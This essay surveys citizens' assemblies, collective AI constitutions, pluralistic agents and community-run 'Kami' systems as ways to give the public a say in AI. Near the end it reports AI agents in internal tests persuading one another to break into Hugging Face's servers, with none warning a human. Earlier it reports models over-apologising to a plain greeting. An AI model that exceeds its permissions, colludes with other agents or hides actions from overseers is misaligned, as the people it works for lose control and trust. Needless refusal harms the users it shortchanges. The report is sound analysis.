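Taiwan's method has a clear advantage over vTaiwan's open invitation because enthusiasts could not join just by signing up. But only people who answered the text message could enter the draw. A random sample of 450 people has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which does not account for differences between people who volunteer and people who ignore the message.

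Anthropic's sample had a more obvious gap, because the organisers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family within the past month and had also read news about it. They added this filter because participants in earlier trials had submitted confused statements. Huang and colleagues defend it by noting that 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required much more than having heard of a product, so it probably excluded many people whom AI would still affect. The survey company also could not balance the sample by race, and all the participants were American, although people in many countries use Claude.

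OpenAI's grant teams had similar trouble. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how the models behaved. One team struggled in the Philippines because speech recognition worked poorly in languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon. Several teams also found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so the results of a single assembly may soon be outdated.

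These problems affect opinion polls too. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an October interview with Tang, Frazier (2026) argues that polls indicate only broadly how the public would judge particular proposals. An assembly can explain the proposals to its members first, but they then know more than the public they represent, and a conclusion that persuades them may not persuade everyone else.

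### What language models do to people's words

Broad listening depends on language models that summarise people's views faithfully. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that these models can remove the conflict from what people said.

Her evidence comes from *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), in which the developers of Polis tested Claude on a 2018 conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude sorted the comments by topic and summarised them. The developers then asked it to write new statements from the summaries that were likely to win consensus. One of these statements ended with "Our differences make us stronger."

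The residents' most popular statements were much more pointed. They voted 143 to 4 for a statement that complained of developers "calling the shots", and 509 to 23 for officials to abstain from votes on projects they had connections to. They also wanted cheaper internet and better traffic flow on a particular road. The residents' statements mostly made demands of local government and companies, which a council could act on. Claude's statements mostly said what "we" should do as a community, and a council would learn almost nothing from them.

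Connor's example shows the risk of one design. The developers used a 2023 model and prompted it for consensus, which encourages bland answers. They never showed the statements to Bowling Green residents, who might have rejected them. Connor also examined newly written statements rather than summaries that people could check against the original comments. Organisers can avoid much of the problem by publishing the popular statements in the residents' own words.

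A newer proposal gives AI a larger role. Weyl and Tang had imagined models that could represent a community in a discussion. In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, which tested agents that represent individuals. An agent interviews a person about a policy, then argues for that person's views with other agents while another model drafts the result.

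Researchers tested three ways for 746 people to take part in dividing an AI safety budget: joining the discussion, sending an agent, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they preferred an agent to the single AI. On average, the agents' score was 68 per cent of the way from the single AI's score to that of direct participation for satisfaction, and 82 per cent for fairness. But "direct" participation meant one person talking with four AI agents, so the study did not compare agents with a discussion among people.

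Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people to see what gave an agent influence. They measured how closely the final budget matched what each person had wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent among four priorities and the group chose 25 per cent for each, the differences add up to 40 points. The match is 100 minus half of that total, or 80.

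Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for exact numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also did better. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. A public body could set the same model and message length for everyone. Without such rules, people who write better instructions or can afford a better model would have more say, which would undermine the equality that makes an assembly democratic.

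### Whether agreement produces usable rules

Huang and colleagues found broad agreement on how a chatbot should behave, but their selection method favoured principles that few people would oppose. They dropped one statement asking the AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights and another asking it to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. Developers most need the public to settle disputes like this one, but selecting statements by bridging score kept it out of the constitution. The remaining principles can still conflict, and the researchers left the model to resolve those conflicts.

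Anthis and colleagues had the same difficulty. When agents wrote policies in ordinary language, they agreed at the first opportunity and the simulated people were easily satisfied. The agents kept disagreeing only when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget among competing priorities.

Connor describes a civic association in a small Dutch city that gave up Polis after one trial. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, found the statements the software identified as consensus unconnected, and thought real consensus required people to meet and talk. Taiwan's assembly avoided this problem because its members discussed specific duties for specific companies. Assemblies seem to produce usable rules when organisers give them a narrow question and a choice with trade-offs.

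### Who has to obey

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer the Democracy Levels framework, a scale for how much power a company or government has handed over. They modelled it partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing: the company or government decides alone |
| L1 | Gives advice |
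| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under agreed conditions |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic's experiment arguably reached L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed its rules for merging, rewording and rejecting statements in advance. By the same definitions, OpenAI's 2025 survey was also L1, because the company chose which changes to make. The original grants funded research and did not give the public a role in any particular decision, so they were closer to L0.

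Taiwan's assembly was also L1 because legislators could have ignored it, but it had the largest consequences of the three because it advised a body that could make law. The levels measure how much power an authority gives up, and an assembly that only advises a powerful authority may achieve more than one with full control over a minor question.

A high level does not guarantee fair representation either. Ovadya and colleagues place the binding decisions that Meta's Oversight Board makes about individual posts at L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately from its level, and warn that binding an authority to a badly made decision can be risky.

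### The case for leaving it to others

One objection is that experts should decide, because a randomly chosen citizen knows little about training AI. Weyl and Tang concede that sortition sacrifices expertise unless organisers supply it. Anthropic's researchers doubted that they could have trained their models without close help from the inventors of Constitutional AI. Aims and means are also hard to separate, which weakens the usual reply that the public should choose the aims and experts the means. For example, early versions of both models apologised for being harmful when a user typed "hey", because the training gave too much weight to avoiding harm. Correcting that weight was a technical repair, but it also changed the balance between caution and usefulness, which is a question of values.

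Others think that elected governments should regulate AI and companies should obey. Ovadya and colleagues answer that regulation isn't enough because companies can act faster, know more about their systems and operate across borders. This is a good reason for companies to consult the public, but a weak reason to treat a company's panel as a substitute for a legislature. A company can choose the question for its assembly and ignore the answer, and voters can't remove it as they can a government. Taiwan's assembly had an effect because elected legislators acted on it.

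A third view is that users and shareholders should decide. Ovadya and colleagues accept that people should make most decisions about their own use of AI, but they think the case for democratic control is strongest when a decision has large effects on third parties who can't reasonably avoid them. They also doubt that the pursuit of profit will serve the public unless governments make companies pay for the harm they cause. They answer the worry that public involvement would slow AI down and help undemocratic countries by arguing that well-designed processes can be quick. Taiwan, for example, went from assembly to law in about four months.

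The most ambitious proposal so far comes from the political scientist Hélène Landemore (2026). *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay she wrote with Tang, calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help set the pace of AI development. The essay appeared in September 2026, shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that progress should be more measured. It argues that neither the companies nor the American and Chinese governments can slow down alone, because each fears that a rival will take the lead.

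Landemore and Tang compare the race to a "stag hunt". A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare, a smaller but more certain meal. Suppose a share of the stag is worth four hares. With one partner, a hunter does better on average by staying if the partner is more than 25 per cent likely to stay. With five partners who decide independently, each must be about 76 per cent likely to stay. Trust therefore matters more as the number of racers grows.

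On this view, the racers need proof that the others have slowed down, and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access to their systems. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and they apply the companies' own definitions of danger. They want the assembly to be a more credible witness. Its members would still depend on technical evaluators to learn what was happening inside the companies, and the Chinese and US governments would both have to accept that the assembly was independent.

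The comparison also depends on every racer preferring a shared slowdown to winning. A government that doubts the danger, or expects its lead to last, might prefer to race even if it were certain its rivals would stop. Game theorists call that situation a prisoner's dilemma, and a credible witness would not be enough to change the government's choice.

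## The case for many community-run AIs instead of one general AI

Public assemblies try to influence the general-purpose models that a few companies build, but Tang and Weyl also argue against the goal of a single general AI. As a minister in 2016, Tang wrote a job description in verse, which *Plurality* reprints. At the end, Tang answers the claim that "the singularity is near" with "The Plurality is here". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. Tang argues that cooperation between people is already a form of superintelligence, and that technology should strengthen it.

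### The argument against a single general AI

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which Weyl co-wrote, criticises what it calls "actually existing AI", the programme of the largest AI companies. It objects to three of the programme's commitments: matching or beating people at human tasks, working without human input, and leaving money and decisions to a small group of engineers. For example, Microsoft spent $1 billion in one year, through OpenAI, on a language model built by about 150 people. Siddarth and colleagues estimate that each employee directed about as much money as an employee of the Soviet planning agency did in 1975.

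Together with Tang's later work, the paper supports this argument:

1. Capability and progress come mainly from cooperation among different people and tools.
2. The pursuit of autonomous general AI concentrates power and shuts most people out of decisions.
3. Technology can take other directions, as it did with the personal computer and the internet.
4. People's values differ and change, so no small group can fix them in advance.
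5. Developers should therefore build many limited systems, each answerable to a community.

Siddarth and colleagues argue that intelligence is social, citing research on early humans, whose stone tools improved very slowly until people had ways to communicate and remember as a group. They also cite an estimate that automation caused 50 to 70 per cent of the recent rise in wage inequality as evidence of its harm. They acknowledge that this automation mostly used older technology, so the estimate is weak evidence about general AI.

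Tang and Weyl do not oppose powerful AI as such. They praise AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because computers were already better than people at this task and the results help medical researchers.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi take a similar view of intelligence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026. They compare language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also organise relations between people. Someone who questions a chatbot draws on the work of the many writers whose texts trained it, although it feels like a conversation with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi therefore think it is a mistake to see these models as future agents with their own goals. But their account does not by itself favour many small systems, since markets and bureaucracies can concentrate power too.

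### Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care

Tang and Caroline Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have developed the argument into a programme called Civic AI. *6-Pack of Care* proposes many small AI systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. Tang and Green call each one a Kami, after the spirits in Japanese tradition that each belong to one river, forest or shrine. The name also stands for "Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence".

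The "6-Pack" is a set of six tests for such a system.

| Part | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | What do the people closest to a problem see that institutions miss? |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable, and what happens if they fail? |
| Competence | Does the system work, and can it fail safely? |
| Responsiveness | Can the people affected challenge a result and force a repair? |
| Solidarity | Do the surrounding rules reward cooperation and let people leave? |
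| Symbiosis | Does the system stay local and limited, and can the community retire it? |

The first four parts follow the phases of care that Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto described in 1990. They form a loop because each repair should reveal new needs. In a talk at Google DeepMind, published as *plurality and 6pack care*, Tang says that a Kami will not stay small on its own, so its designers have to cap its resources, set an end date and require new democratic approval before it takes on a wider role.

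The community can correct a Kami or shut it down, but it is often unclear who belongs to the community. Civic AI concedes in its FAQ that it has not settled who decides what counts as "local", or who may pass a dispute to a higher level.

In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, Tang (2025) applies the same thinking to alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values and intentions. Tang objects that staff at a few companies choose the training data and decide what counts as aligned. Tang compares this to Facebook's global content rules, which failed to stop the disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar.

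Tang proposes three changes. Companies should publish the rules for their models, and a model should cite the rule behind an answer. Laws should let users take their data to a rival service. Communities should have their own assistants, trained to give answers that people with opposing views find reasonable.

Tang's two main examples are Community Notes and Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements. Community Notes is one system on one company's platform, so it is better evidence for public input into a shared system than for many separate systems. In *Kami*, Tang (2026) acknowledges that the government's bill was already moving through parliament when the assembly made its recommendation.

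### A care home's assistant, from complaint to repair

Tang and Green name care homes as one place to use Civic AI. Suppose a home in Taiwan wants a Kami to keep notes on residents' meals. Residents, relatives, staff and the manager first agree on a contract. The Kami may record meals and remind staff about them, but not handle medicines. A named nurse is accountable for it, a missed meal triggers a pause, and the contract ends after a year.

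A resident then complains that staff have stopped offering her supper. She receives a copy of her complaint in her own words and can correct it. The Kami pauses and staff return to paper notes. Its log shows that she had said "not yet" in Taiwanese Hokkien and that it had recorded this as a refusal.

Residents and staff write a list of phrases that mean "later", and the developer uses it to test a corrected version. For a week the new version runs in "shadow mode", in which staff compare its notes with their own but do not act on its notes. It then returns to one corridor, and later to the whole home. The manager must adopt any other changes the residents request or explain in writing why not. The home publishes an account of the error that omits the resident's name and shares the test phrases with other homes.

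Tang and Green's project proposes all of these safeguards, and most of them would improve any software. The harder problem is power, because the manager pays for the system and may ignore the residents, and someone with dementia may never complain. The residents have control only if the contract binds the manager. Tang and Green accept that being local is "not proof of community control".

### What exists so far

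Tang stores one Kami's memory, sources and rules on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of RAM. It helped prepare a talk in July 2026 under the rule that every claim must have a recorded source. In *Democracy Needs AI That Listens*, Tang introduces an essay by another Kami, which Tang and Tenzin Yangtso keep on a small computer in their hand luggage. Tang and Green also link to an event where a related tool helped answer 266 questions from the public in writing.

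These are demonstrations by the project's own founders, who did not measure whether a community did better with a Kami than with an ordinary commercial assistant.

In a January 2026 debate on the podcast *Doom Debates*, Tang gave Taiwan's system for removing scam advertisements as an example of a local Kami (Shapira and Tang, 2026). The system uses AI to detect familiar scam advertisements, ask the celebrities they impersonate whether they are genuine, and have the fakes removed. It protects a country of 23 million people, so it is "local" in a much looser sense than a system for a care home.

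The project also makes a technical case for small systems. Civic AI's *Inside the Kami* draws on the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who favours specialised AI partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no algorithm is best at every class of problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including ones that nobody will ever face. Real problems have a lot in common, so one general model can still beat many specialised ones. The stronger argument for narrow systems is that they are easier to test.

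### Which AI work should speed up

Tang used that argument in September 2026, when a Japanese television programme asked whether it was time to put the brakes on AI. Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, replies that "AI" covers as wide a range as "means of transport", from bicycles to rockets. Tang argues that work on translation should keep accelerating because it is known to be safe and helps countries cooperate, and that developers should redirect computing power meant for systems "even further beyond our understanding than rockets" to areas known to be safe.

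Tang judges an AI system by whether society's ability to check it keeps up with what it can do. People can work out how to check an AI that only folds proteins or only folds clothes, but they will struggle to check one that can do anything and decides for itself what to do. Tang therefore worries more about a large model training an even larger one than about a large model training a smaller one.

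The test is sensible, but work classed as safe can lead to unknown work. Tang's own example of safe work is machine translation, and Farrell and Shalizi note that today's language models grew out of a technical improvement in that field.

### Does progress still depend on people?

Recent results in mathematics challenge the claim that capability comes from cooperation among people. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* In October, Anthropic announced that a Claude model, with no human input, had found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science.

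The models learned from centuries of human mathematics, as a defender of plurality can point out, but this does not show that further progress needs human participation. The 10,000 agents fit the idea that intelligence is social, but they were all machines.

Civic AI has a better reply, which does not depend on what machines can do. It argues that people should take part in decisions because they are affected by them, even if an AI would choose better. On this view, an AI that can prove theorems without human help doesn't weaken anyone's right to a say in how their care home is run. But making this reply means giving up the claim that plural systems will be more capable, which was much of the original case against general AI.

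### A few companies and their rivals

The evidence that AI concentrates power has grown since 2021. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for language models that businesses connect to their own software. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), Stanger argues that a few firms are setting the rules of public life, and that the people who live under those rules can neither leave nor object.

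The same facts make it harder to believe that a different direction is available. Tang's main precedent is the personal computer, which freed people from terminals connected to a distant mainframe. But hobbyists could afford personal computers, whereas no neighbourhood can afford to train a leading AI model. A company that switches to building something more modest may also lose to one that doesn't. A reader of Tang's DeepMind talk similarly argued that if some AIs operate within limits and others don't, the unlimited ones will have a huge advantage.

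Tang answers that this is true only where attack is easier than defence, and that societies can invest in making defence easier. Civic AI adds measures that don't rely on companies' goodwill, such as laws that let users switch services and government contracts only for systems that outsiders can audit. Utah already has a switching law for social media. These measures could make room for community systems, but they give the leading companies little reason to stop pursuing general AI.

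Community systems may also depend on those companies. Tang's Kami can run on the laptop or send its work to an outside provider, which Tang stresses is replaceable. Either way, someone else has to train the underlying model. When a reader asked how communities could change an AI's values, Tang pointed to an OpenAI model that applies rules each community writes for itself. If OpenAI stopped releasing such models, communities could keep their copies but would fall behind. In *Reframing Impact Democratization*, Tang (2026) warns that a community with its own computers but no power to align the AI on them has given up "the sovereignty of alignment".

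### Limits that apply to everyone

There is good evidence that one set of values suits many people badly. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite research that found ChatGPT's cultural outlook matched no real population. They argue that training a model on average preferences can erase minority views. They tested four models on 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement or missing information, and judged that only 13.7 per cent of the answers handled the difficulty properly.

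Bao and colleagues still want firm limits on safety, law and privacy to come first, with room for different values within those limits. A community that let its AI help design a biological weapon would endanger everyone else, however fairly its members had voted.

Tang (2026) agrees in *2026-08-29 Platform Originals*, favouring free local experiments where people can reverse the harm and tests before release where they can't, as with biological and cyber weapons. Siddarth and colleagues also placed their many approaches inside a framework of human rights. The claim that no small group can fix values in advance therefore needs an exception for the most dangerous uses, and some authority above the communities has to enforce that exception.

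### Are many AIs harder to police?

Enforcement could be harder with many independent systems. If 1,000 systems each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 63 per cent. Variety adds to the danger when a single failure is enough to cause harm, although it protects a society when several systems must fail together.

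Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He argues that broad access lets defenders secure their own systems, and that people can use one developer's AI to check another's. He prefers several competing companies to one, and also favors models that anyone can download.

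Research on surveillance partly supports him. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that centralised systems suit authoritarian governments because fewer institutions can block them, but it warns that fragmented systems also carry risks.

Naam's idea of mutual checking works best when the AIs make different mistakes. If three checkers each miss one fault in ten and their errors are independent, only one fault in 1,000 will get past all three. If they share a base model and its blind spots, they may all miss the same one in ten. A thousand Kami built on the same model could share a weakness, like the linked computers in Weyl's security example.

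The number of agents is also a poor guide to who controls them. OpenAI's 10,000 agents had one owner, which could set their goal and switch them off, so they were not plural in the book's sense. A single model that many towns governed jointly would come closer. Naam's competing companies fall in between, because they spread power among firms but give none to communities.

Tang describes an incident in which having many AI agents did not by itself provide protection. AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests persuaded one another on a message board to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents did not join in, but none of them warned a human.

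Naam says he would change his mind if he believed one AI model alone could pose a serious risk of human extinction. Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, believes that such systems are coming, and he doubts that local defences could survive a struggle between them. Tang would not estimate the risk of catastrophe, calling it "not a number" because researchers can't yet reliably interpret what happens inside the models. If Tang is right, nobody can yet rule out the risk that Naam says would change his mind.

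Tang and Green do not claim to remove this danger. They write that Civic AI "complements frontier alignment" and does not solve the control problem, which is how to keep the most powerful models under human control. Tang separates making one AI loyal to its user from keeping a society of loyal AIs out of conflict, and offers the 6-Pack only for the second task. This claim is smaller than that of Siddarth and colleagues, who in 2021 wanted funders and researchers to turn away from general AI. Residents of a care home could fully control their Kami and still be unable to stop a dangerous model in a company's data centre.
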